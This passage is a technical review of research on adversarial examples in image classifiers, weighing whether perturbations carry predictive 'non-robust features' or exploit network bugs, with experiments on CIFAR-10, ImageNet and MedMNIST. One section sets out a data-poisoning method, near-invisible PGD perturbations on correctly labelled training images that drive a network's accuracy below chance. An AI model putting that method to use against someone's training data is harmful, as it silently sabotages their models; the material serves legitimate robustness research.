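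Engstrom and colleagues used this result in their reply to Nakkiran. They argued that if PGD added only a trace of useful patterns, the new network should have learned mostly from the shapes. But networks do not always learn more from the faint patterns than from the shapes. Nakkiran repeated the permuted-target experiment with standard PGD on a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the new network gave the true class 33.2% of the time and the shifted class 27.3%. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, it gave the true class 23.7% of the time and the shifted class 40.4%.

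A network that had learned only shapes from this set would score far below 23.7%, so the basic finding still holds. But how much a network learns from the perturbations rather than the shapes varies with the attack and the network. Nakkiran ran PGD for 10 steps instead of 100, which may have made the perturbations less informative. The 2019 figures are therefore not enough to conclude that networks generally favour non-robust features over visible ones when both predict the label.

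### What the gap to ordinary training means

On CIFAR-10, training on perturbations gave 43.7% or 63.3% accuracy, and training on ordinary images gave 95.3%. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues relied mainly on robust features and had 90.8% standard accuracy. Since 90.8 and 63.3 add up to far more than 95.3, many photographs must contain enough of both robust and non-robust features for a network to classify them from either. The difference in accuracy between training on ordinary images and training on perturbations is therefore not the share that comes from robust features.

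The second network is also at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how well the patterns predict labels. PGD adds only patterns that the first network responds to, and in the permuted-target set the shapes compete with them. It is also hard to know when to stop training. Developers normally check progress on held-out images, but held-out images from a permuted-target or random-target set are mislabelled in the same way as the training images, so good accuracy on them does not imply good accuracy on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported accuracy at the end of training, even where it had been higher earlier.

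A different method can close much of the gap. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) perturbed CIFAR-10 images using 250 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255, then relabelled each image with the class the attacked network now assigned it. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 79.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, and four other architectures scored between 74% and 79%.

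This test was easier than the permuted-target set in one respect, because the attack was untargeted and each image could end up in whichever wrong class was easiest to reach. If cats mostly became dogs and trucks mostly became cars, visible shapes would still help the new network tell animals from vehicles. The new labels also carry information about the attacked network. Fowl and colleagues used that network to label photographs of house numbers, and a ResNet-18 trained on them had 30.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the photographs showed no animals or vehicles.

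So the 43.7% figure shows that a network can learn a good deal about ordinary photographs from perturbations found by PGD, even when everything visible in the training images misleads it. It does not estimate how much a classifier depends on non-robust features.

### One perturbation for many images

Classifiers learn much less from the perturbations that other attacks produce. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that moves a large share of all images towards a chosen class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared these patterns with standard perturbations, which an attacker computes separately for each image. They repeated the random-target experiment with ResNet-18s on ImageNet-M10, ten equally large classes from ImageNet. Universal perturbations fail on some images, so the researchers used only images on which the attack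 had succeeded and cut the comparison set to the same size.

With an L2 budget of 6, networks trained on standard perturbations had 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images, and networks trained on universal perturbations had 23.2%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1, the accuracies were 64.3% and 23.3%. Random guessing gives 10% in both cases. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 can exceed 30% when its internal features are fixed at their random starting values, so 23% is a weak result.

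The small signal might have come entirely from slight changes to robust features. To test this, Park and colleagues built a permuted-target version with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 26.5% with random targets to 19.1%, still above chance even though the shapes now pointed to the wrong labels. Universal perturbations therefore seem to contain some useful non-robust patterns, but far fewer than standard perturbations do.

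One possible reason is that if every image labelled "bird" contains the same added pattern, a network can learn that exact pattern as a marker for the label, even if it doesn't occur in photographs of birds. But increasing the number of different universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally.

Park and colleagues also varied how many images had to share a perturbation. Accuracy was 74.5% when each image had its own, between 57% and 61% when two to eight images shared one, 34.3% for 16 images and 21.8% for 32. Splitting the budget does not fully explain the loss, because standard perturbations with half the budget still gave 76.6%, while perturbations shared by two images at the full budget gave 57.1%. So the part of a standard perturbation that a classifier learns most from seems to depend on the image it modifies. A useful non-robust feature of this kind would be more like a small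 adjustment to what is already in the picture than a fixed pattern that indicates "bird" wherever it appears.

This also shows that a perturbation can reliably fool one network even when another network learns very little from it, a distinction the original experiment did not make. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are a more extreme case. The success of an attack therefore does not measure how much predictive information the perturbation contains.

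### Tests from 2025 and 2026

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of everyday photographs, mostly collected from the web, so their faint patterns might be peculiar to such collections. In April 2026, Mouton and colleagues reported running the random-target experiment on five medical tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small biomedical images that includes X-rays, ultrasound, CT scans and tissue slides. For each task, they trained a convolutional network and perturbed the images it classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new network of the same design on the relabelled images.

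Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class. A classifier that always gives the most common answer does no better than chance on this measure, which avoids the problem with the dogs in Restricted ImageNet. On PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue, the new network had 59.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.6% after ordinary training and 11% by chance. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, it had 81.6%, compared with 50% by chance. The networks for the other three tasks were also well above chance.

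Mouton and colleagues did not run a permuted-target version, so part of the accuracy could come from nudges to robust features. Their 81.6% on the two-class pneumonia task seems to belong with the easier test. They describe the robust features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which suggests that the random draw could return an image's own class. If it could not, every pneumonia image would have been relabelled "no pneumonia" and vice versa, making this a permuted-target set. They tested only convolutional networks on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they list larger images and newer designs as open questions.

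*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which studies methods for making a network forget chosen training data, reports a related test on an already trained network. The test continued training the network on its original images plus perturbed copies of a tenth of them, labelled with the network's own wrong answers. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly. This is weak support for the view that perturbations are generalising features, because the network already gave those answers before the extra training, so the new examples required little change, and it still had all the original images to learn from.

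### Perturbed images with their correct labels

The permuted-target result has a consequence that is easier to see if the labels are left alone. Nakkiran derived it in two steps:

1. Suppose the training images are perturbed towards the next class and labelled as that class. A network trained on them tends to give ordinary photographs their true labels.
2. Class names are arbitrary, so rename every training label as the class before it. The images now have their correct labels again. The network learns exactly what it did before, except that each of its answers is also one class earlier.

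Dogs, for example, come after deer in the CIFAR-10 list of classes. The deer in this training set contain patterns of dogs and are labelled "deer", so the network learns that dog patterns mean "deer" and calls an ordinary dog a deer. Nakkiran concluded from the 43.7% result that someone who perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within an L2 budget of 0.5 could make a network give these shifted answers 43.7% of the time. The same renaming of classes implies that the network would give the correct answer only 16.2% of the time. Deliberately damaging training data in this way is called data poisoning. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with its labels, and the changes to the images would be nearly invisible.

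Nakkiran did not test this, but Fowl and colleagues later did. When they trained a ResNet-18 on correctly labelled images with untargeted perturbations, using an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.5%. Accuracy fell further as the number of PGD steps rose, from 16.5% at 50 steps to 9.9% at 100 and 6.3% at 250. On the full ImageNet dataset, perturbing each class's images towards another fixed class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

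The pattern of the network's errors is better evidence than low accuracy that it learned real patterns with the wrong names, because a network that had learned nothing useful would also have low accuracy. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each class towards the class three places further down the list and kept the correct labels. The trained network then confused the same pairs of classes in the opposite direction, as Nakkiran's argument predicts. It also classified almost 100% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only about 6% of the same images without their perturbations.

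Two further results fit the features account. Perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network did little damage, leaving a ResNet-18 with 81.8% accuracy. When Fowl and colleagues trained adversarially on the class-targeted images, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, as expected if adversarial training makes a network ignore patterns that a small change can reverse. The poisoning requires control of nearly all the data. When one training image in ten was clean, accuracy was 85.3%, slightly higher than the 82.3% from training on the clean images alone.

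In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues again used images relabelled as their target classes, but removed every picture of a cat before training. The label "cat" then appeared only on aeroplanes that PGD had perturbed towards "cat", yet the trained network could recognise ordinary cats. Removing the cats had also removed every image labelled "frog", because cats had been perturbed towards that class. The network tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, the label that pictures of frogs had carried in its training set. It had learned the shapes as well as the faint patterns, and it used the shapes when the label matching the patterns was missing from the training set.

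## Does the result show features in the data, or something else passed between networks?

Ilyas and colleagues took the 43.7% accuracy from the permuted-target set as evidence that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of real photographs. Others accept the figure but suggest that the new network might have learned from slight changes to visible, robust features. Or it might have reconstructed the attacked network from clues in the training set, regardless of what that network had learned.

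### Leakage of robust features

PGD slightly changes the robust features in an image. In the random-target set, these changes can help a network classify ordinary photographs, but in the permuted-target set the robust features still indicate the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues give this difference as one of their main reasons for making the permuted-target set.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could gain from robust features in each set. The features were the ten class scores of a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. Because the scores are linear, Goh could prove their robustness instead of estimating it. No attack within an L2 budget of 0.25 could make any score's correlation with its class negative, and at least 80% of the model's predictions on test images would stay the same under any such attack. Goh then trained a linear classifier on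 only these ten scores. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81% after training on the permuted-target set, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but this seems to be a slip, because the random-target accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Leakage is therefore proportionally larger than Goh's comparison implies. Goh also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. Goh's two accuracies are close to the 25.2% and 5.8% that Ilyas and colleagues found in their control experiment.

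One weakness of Goh's test is that PGD had a budget of 0.5 on the training images, twice the budget at which Goh proved the features robust. The 6.81% accuracy makes this less worrying, because if PGD had reversed the ten features, they would have pointed to the correct class in ordinary photographs and accuracy would have been above chance.

The permuted-target set does not completely neutralise visible features, because it has ten classes instead of two. In CIFAR-10's order, eight of the ten classes move to a label of the same broad kind, such as ships to trucks and cats to deer. Only cars, which become birds, and horses, which become ships, cross between vehicles and animals. So whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle still predicts fairly well which of the two its label names.

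A network that used only this cue, and divided its answers evenly among the labels that accompany animals or vehicles in the training set, would be right only about 16% of the time on ordinary photographs. But a network could also use the cue to narrow the choice and then use the faint patterns to decide, so some of the 43.7% may depend on shapes. Goh's result suggests that the more specific shapes lower accuracy by more than the broad ones raise it.

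### Copying the attacked network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy. He then replaced every training label with this network's prediction and discarded the images it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 unmodified, mislabelled images. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% test accuracy.

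Wallace explains the result as distillation, a standard technique in which a new network learns to reproduce the answers of a trained one (the teacher). The labels in the set are wrong, but they contain information about the teacher because they are its answers. Wallace argued that the perturbed images of Ilyas and colleagues work the same way, because each has the label the attacked network gives it.

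Distillation can succeed even with images unrelated to the task. Wallace trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, then had it label the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The network labelled one dress an 8. A student network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

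The student trained on mislabelled photographs, however, may have learned from cues that people can see. A teacher with 63% accuracy makes understandable mistakes, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest that it might call a horse a frog because the background is green. The student would then associate green with frogs, which is often right. This is much less likely with the permuted-target set, which gives every picture in a class the same wrong label, whatever the picture looks like. Wallace's experiment shows that wrong labels can carry useful information, but not that visible cues account for the 43.7%.

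Engstrom and colleagues mostly accepted Wallace's description. They replied that the student cannot be copying the teacher's weights, because networks of other designs also learn from the perturbed images. They said it can copy the teacher's features, which is "actually precisely our hypothesis too". If the perturbations altered only features that fail on new photographs, the student would learn those features and fail as well.

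They also doubted that a set of teacher-labelled images is generally enough to reconstruct a deep network. A linear classifier has so few adjustable numbers that its answers on slightly more points than it has input values can determine it. But a deep network is flexible enough to agree with the teacher on every training image and differ elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues cite a failed attempt by Smitha Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers on random noise.

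Their best evidence came from Nakkiran, whose non-transferring perturbations also change the teacher's answer to the new label. A student trained on these images does not learn to classify ordinary photographs, though it should if any images labelled in agreement with the teacher were enough to copy it. This refutes the broad version of the copying account, but not a narrower one in which the student recovers only the parts of the teacher that PGD exposes and that a new network readily learns. The narrower version predicts the same accuracies as the features account in all of these experiments.

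The two accounts can still make different predictions when the teacher has learned nothing that generalises. Wallace placed 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network, the teacher, until it memorised them all. He then perturbed each point until the teacher changed its answer, and trained a student on the perturbed points, using the teacher's new answers as labels. The student gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would get 16 right on average, and 23 or more about 1% of the time. Because the labels were random, no feature could have predicted them for new points, yet the student seems to have recovered some of what the teacher had memorised.

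So copying does not require useful features. But Wallace tested the student on the same points that the teacher had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used photographs that neither network had seen. Their student would have done no better than chance unless what it copied also applied to new photographs. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the information it copied from the teacher is about photographs. The copied part of the teacher may still differ from the part that makes the teacher vulnerable, as in Goh's mixtures of a robust, predictive feature with fragile noise.

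### What the theory proves

Soichiro Kumano and colleagues turned the copying mechanism into theorems. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and trains for unlimited time. They assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two images value by value and adding the results gives a number close to zero. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Spencer Frei and colleagues shows that the network's answer for an image z is the sign of

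f(z) = Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the product just described, which measures how similar z is to the training image xₙ. The network in effect takes a vote among the training images, each with a positive weight λₙ and a label yₙ. Writing w for the sum of all λₙyₙxₙ, the score is just ⟨w, z⟩. The best attack towards a target label t therefore adds

δ = ε · t · w / ‖w‖

This perturbation is a faint blend of all the training images, with a sign that depends on the target.

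The student trains on the perturbed images under their target labels, and its answers are also a vote. Its vote multiplies each perturbed image by its label t. Since t × t = 1, the perturbation always contributes ε · w / ‖w‖, whichever target the attacker chose. The student's score is therefore

g(z) = (weighted average of tₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε · f(z) / ‖w‖

The first term comes from the visible content of the images under their new labels, and the second is the teacher's score, rescaled. If the targets are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel, while the perturbations' contributions to the second add up. For a test image slightly similar to all N training images, the first term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of values in an image. The second is of order d/√N, so with enough images the student gives the same answers as the teacher.

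The main exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images without weakly resembling many others. For these, the mislabelled images can outweigh the perturbations. The proof for natural images also assumes that the weighted similarities do not cancel in unusual ways.

### The permuted-target gap

With two classes, the permuted-target version reverses every label, so the visible content pushes the student's predictions away from the teacher's instead of cancelling out. Kumano and colleagues treat this case only in an appendix, where they also assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. That assumption is close to what the permuted-target experiment was meant to test.

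Their formula shows why they need something extra. Suppose the images are exactly orthogonal, all have length √d, and all have equal weight in both votes. Let S be the sum of yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩. With reversed labels, the two terms become

g(z) = −S / N + ε · S / √(dN)

The student agrees with the teacher only if ε is larger than √(d/N). But the theorem requires the perturbed images to be nearly orthogonal, which keeps ε below that value. In the range the proof covers, this student would learn the visible content and misclassify ordinary images. Kumano and colleagues note that practical perturbation budgets are much larger than their theorem permits. The formula suggests that a large enough perturbation would outweigh the visible content, but the proof does not cover perturbations of that size.

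The theory also differs from practice by using the same perturbation for every image, apart from its sign. Park and colleagues found that networks learn far less from perturbations shared by many images than from those computed for each image separately.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed several of these restrictions. Their theorems allow any data distribution, any budget and a finite training time, but need a very wide hidden layer. With the simplest loss, the perturbation of an image xₙ points along

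Σ yₖ · Φ(xₙ, xₖ) · xₖ

plus a remainder that becomes relatively small as d or the training time grows. For a network with the common ReLU activation, Φ is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron responds to both images. The perturbation is still a blend of training images, but it now gives more weight to those that activate the same neurons as xₙ.

One of their theorems covers a student trained on the perturbations alone, without the visible content. With high probability, the student agrees with the teacher about an image z if simplified versions of the two networks' scores are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. Both simplified scores are votes among the original training images and differ only in their positive weights, so they often have the same sign. But requiring the same sign assumes a good part of the conclusion, and the theorem does not determine how many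 real photographs meet that condition.

The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square is over 9 million, although about 100 neurons were enough in tests on artificial data. In a network of the required width, the weights also change very little during training, unlike in most practical networks.

### Learning without predictive features

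Neither theory requires patterns that predict the labels of new images, or patterns that people cannot see. In *Theoretical Understanding*, Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust. Their artificial experiment removes predictive features completely by replacing the teacher's training images with lists of random numbers and giving them random labels, so the teacher can only memorise them. They then generate 10,000 new random lists, perturb them towards random targets and train a student on the perturbed lists.

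The student gave the teacher's memorised labels 63% of the time when each list had 100 values, 80% when it had 1,000, and 99% when it had 10,000. Students trained on random lists without perturbations stayed near 50%. This experiment is much larger than Wallace's, which used 32 points, and its result is far clearer.

Kumano and colleagues say their work supports the view that perturbations contain "class features". In their theorems, though, a class feature is a blend of the teacher's training examples, and it can consist entirely of memorised coincidences. Ilyas and colleagues meant something stronger, a pattern that correlates with the label over the whole distribution. The theorems show that a student can inherit a teacher's answers, right or wrong, but they don't explain why the teacher's answers are right on new photographs.

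Kumano and colleagues also ran the experiment on real images, with a convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. In their random-target version, the target was always one of the nine wrong classes. They also perturbed random noise towards random targets, so that the training images contained no photograph at all. With L2 perturbations, the students had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

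| Dataset | Random wrong class | Next class | Perturbed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The 42.8% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues got with a different network. But on CIFAR-10 the student learned nothing useful from perturbed noise, even though the perturbations came from an attack on the teacher. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the student simply copies the teacher. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural images, or that the classifier cannot extract patterns from it that apply to photographs. Park's results also suggest that what a student learns from a perturbation depends on the photograph it was added to.

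Because a student can copy useless knowledge, evidence from unmodified photographs with no student involved is helpful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%.

They then blurred the photographs with a filter that removes fine detail. Strong filtering cut the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had classified correctly. Milder filtering raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on those that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly. Fine detail therefore seems to help the standard network with some photographs and mislead it on others.

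Selection explains part of both changes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the photographs by the networks' original answers, so almost any disturbance would lower an accuracy that started at 100% and could only raise one that started at 0%. With the milder filter, accuracy was still 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly, which suggests that selection is not the whole explanation, although those photographs were probably easier too. Fine detail also includes more than the patterns that PGD alters.

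### Usefulness without labels

If the patterns are really in the photographs, we might expect them to help networks that learn from photographs in other ways. Li and colleagues' stricter test of usefulness is based on this idea and includes three kinds of training without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

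They used another procedure from the 2019 paper rather than the random-target or permuted-target sets. It adjusts an unrelated photograph until it produces the same response in a chosen network's last internal layer as the original image does, then gives the result the original's label. If the network had standard training, the result still looks like the unrelated photograph, and the link to its label is mostly non-robust. If the network was adversarially trained, the result looks like the original.

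Each result is a ratio to the accuracy obtained from natural images. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.433 for the non-robust images and 0.791 for the robust ones. The differences were larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

| Kind of training | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

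Li and colleagues give 0.134 as the lowest ratio for the non-robust images on this dataset, but they also list a lower one, 0.074, for contrastive learning. Both are far below the 0.645 from training with labels. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, like the "backdoor" patterns an attacker can plant in training data to trigger a chosen answer.

The way Li and colleagues built the images could also explain the low ratios. A non-robust image labelled "frog" might look like a truck, with only a faint pattern linking it to frogs. Training without labels does not specifically push a network to encode that pattern, and the network can learn a great deal from the truck. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs using the same altered images, so the classifier had to predict "frog" from outputs that mostly described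 a truck. It would do badly even if the faint pattern were excellent evidence of a frog. The robust images do not have this problem, because their visible content matches their labels.

The low ratios therefore show that label-free training mostly misses these patterns when a picture contains other things to learn, not that the patterns fail to predict labels. Another reason contrastive learning may miss them is that the altered copies it compares typically differ in cropping and colour, which could disrupt a faint pattern.

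Li and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained in different ways. Perturbations computed for a ResNet-50 trained with labels often fooled two other designs trained with labels, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3, but seldom fooled another ResNet-50 that had learned its features by contrastive learning. In a related test on two smaller networks, perturbations that greatly increased the loss for labels had little effect on the contrastive loss, and vice versa.

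This counts against the idea that networks share a weakness because they share an architecture, since the weakness followed the kind of training. It fits the features account if training with labels rewards a network for using faint predictive patterns and other kinds of training do not. But training with labels could also produce a common defect unrelated to predictive patterns, and the transfer results alone don't show which explanation is right.

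## Are some adversarial perturbations only errors of the classifier?

Even if many perturbations alter useful features, others could exploit weaknesses that have nothing to do with the data. One way to tell them apart is to test whether a perturbation made for one network transfers to others. A perturbation that exploits a fault peculiar to one network should fool only that network, whereas one that alters a predictive pattern should affect any network that has learned the pattern.

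### Shared features or shared faults

Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned more from the permuted-target set were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's perturbations. In the features account, both results depend on how many of the ResNet-50's faint patterns a design tends to pick up. A design that picks up many of them can learn from images in which only those patterns match the true classes, and an attack that alters the patterns will also fool it.

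The rival explanation is that networks trained on the same task develop the same faults, and transfer alone fits this explanation just as well. In small artificial networks, for example, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports transfer rates of 98% between networks that arrange their features alike and 5% between networks that do not. But shared faults do not explain why the designs that were easier to fool also learned more about real photographs, since they could learn nothing useful from faults unrelated to the labels.

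Still, a design's general similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results. A more similar design might copy more of what the ResNet-50 learned and also share more of its faults, even if it learned nothing from those faults.

Recent studies have found that transfer depends heavily on how the two networks were built and trained. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that transfer depends mostly on the relationship between the attacked network and the target. A shared architecture mattered more for one type of attack, while shared training data and pretraining (the general training a network receives before its specific task) mattered more for another. These findings are compatible with both the features account and the shared-faults account, since under either, similar networks should fail in similar ways.

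Other results fit less well with the idea that transfer is a sign of non-robust features in particular. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations computed for adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed for standard networks, which tend to work on only one model unless the architectures are closely related, as with DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero for pairs that included a standard network, but consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained networks. PGD perturbations transferred in the same pattern.

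Adversarially trained networks rely less on non-robust features, so their perturbations should transfer less if transfer depends only on those features. If they don't, a likely explanation is that the networks share robust features, which a large enough perturbation can also alter. Transfer is therefore evidence that two networks share something, but other tests are needed to identify it.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

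Nakkiran looked for perturbations that do not transfer and tested whether a network could learn anything from them. According to the introduction to the *Distill* discussion by Engstrom and colleagues, he was sceptical of the 2019 results at first, but found them easy to reproduce under many settings. In his own experiment, he then changed only how he computed the perturbations.

An ordinary targeted attack that makes a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane may turn the picture slightly bluer, because photographs of aeroplanes often contain sky. Other networks have learned the same association, so the change affects them too. To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights, then searched for a perturbation that made the original network classify the dog as "airplane" while the other ten still classified it as "dog". Any change that pushed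 all the networks towards "airplane" made it harder to keep the other ten at "dog", so the search favoured changes that affected only the original network.

He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search. He also used them to build a permuted-target set, trained another new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

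| | PGD, L∞ | Non-transferring, L∞ | PGD, L2 | Non-transferring, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Produces the target class in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the set gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the set gives the shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

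The non-transferring perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful about the true classes from them. It learned from the shapes instead and classified ordinary dogs as frogs, consistent with its training labels.

The accuracy of 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because of how the attack searched for perturbations. It had to keep ten networks confident that the picture showed a dog, so it may have added faint dog patterns as well as avoiding aeroplane patterns. In a permuted-target set, extra dog patterns strengthen the association between dogs and the wrong label, which could hide a small amount of useful information about the target class.

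A random-target set is a better test for such a remnant, because the original class no longer predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues built one with Nakkiran's method. A network trained on it classified 11.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD perturbations, so any remnant is very small. In their permuted-target version, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.8%.

The attacked network may still have learned a real pattern that networks of its design seldom learn. A perturbation based on that pattern would not transfer, and a new network would probably not learn from it either. The experiment can therefore rule out only patterns that these networks commonly learn.

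The budgets also limit the comparison with the 2019 experiment. Nakkiran's L2 budget was 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, and his L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. A larger budget gives the search more room to meet both goals, so these results do not establish that non-transferring perturbations are equally easy to find within an L2 budget of 0.5.

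### Black and white squares

The attacked network in that experiment had learned from photographs, which may contain non-robust features. Nakkiran also designed a dataset with no non-robust features, at least under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data, and showed that standard training on it can still produce a fragile network.

Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is all white (every value is +1) or all black (every value is −1). Every value then shifts randomly by up to 0.1 in either direction. The label names the colour, but a random 10% of the labels are wrong.

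A simple classifier can add up all the values and answer "white" if the total is positive. The values of a white image are never below 0.9, so they and their total stay positive under any attack with an L∞ budget below 0.9. The classifier therefore names the colour correctly under every such attack. It disagrees with the 10% of labels that are wrong, as any classifier that always names the colour correctly must.

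Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, a ninetieth of what the simple classifier can withstand, was then enough to reverse the ResNet's answer on almost every test image.

To match the wrong labels, the network has to tell mislabelled white images from correctly labelled ones, and they differ only in their random pixel noise. It must therefore become very sensitive to noise that has no connection with the colour. A simplified calculation shows how this can make a perturbation of 0.01 sufficient. About 5,000 of the training images are white, and about 500 of those have the label "black". Suppose that a classifier memorises these 500 as follows:

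1. It adds their noise patterns together, value by value, to get one combined pattern.
2. For any white image, it multiplies the image's noise by the combined pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. This gives a matching score.
3. If the score is high enough, it answers "black".

A mislabelled training image scores about 10 on average, because its own noise is part of the combined pattern. Any other white image scores about 0. Scores in both groups vary by about 4 from image to image, so the score picks out most of the mislabelled images, though not perfectly. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.01 in the direction of the combined pattern, whose values have an average size of about 1.03, the score rises by 0.01 × 3,072 × 1.03 ≈ 32. That is about three times the rise needed to resemble a mislabelled image. The perturbation works for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues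 gave, that many tiny changes add up, but the pattern it follows comes only from the noise in 500 training images.

A ResNet-18 would fit the labels with a more complicated function, but the timing of the failure supports this explanation. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data and became fragile later, as it fitted the remaining labels. Nakkiran reports that the failure requires both label noise and pixel noise. The label noise creates the exceptions that the network memorises, and the pixel noise lets it tell them apart.

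*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed that this can also happen beyond the squares. It used simple theoretical models and experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST to show that fitting wrong labels can make a network much more vulnerable while its test accuracy stays high. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabelled examples, or some correctly labelled but unusual ones. Part of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from discouraging memorisation, rather than from making a network ignore predictive patterns.

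*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that a classifier that matches every training label must be vulnerable if the inputs lie in a bounded region, a fixed share of the labels are wrong at random, and the training set is large enough. With enough examples, most inputs have a mislabelled example nearby, where the classifier has learned the wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, however, human labelling mistakes did less harm than uniformly random ones. Since most errors in real datasets are human mistakes, the squares probably exaggerate how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from wrong labels.

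### The reply from the 2019 team

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both experiments and pointed out that they had never ruled out bugs. Their main claim was that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial perturbations, because some perturbations alter useful features. This can be true even if other perturbations do not.

The reply is logically sound, but it defends a narrower claim than some of the wording in the 2019 paper suggests. In their introduction, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features" and mention no other cause. Many readers took this as a complete explanation. Under the narrower claim, bugs and non-robust features can each make a network fail, so a network that ignored every non-robust feature could still be vulnerable.

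Engstrom and colleagues also argued that the non-transferring perturbations strengthen their account of transfer. When they added Nakkiran's perturbations to their comparison of the five designs, the new point fell on the existing trend, with almost no transfer and almost no learning. This is some evidence against the shared-faults reading. Nakkiran's search removed whatever the networks had in common, and the useful information disappeared with it, whereas if the networks had shared only faults, there would have been no useful information to lose.

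They also concluded from the squares that a standard network does not become vulnerable on this dataset without label noise or overfitting. The dataset therefore matters as well as the training method, but a vulnerability that originates in the data can still be a bug. Here the dataset matters because it contains wrong labels for the network to memorise, not because it contains fragile patterns that predict the right ones.

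### Sorting perturbations into features and bugs

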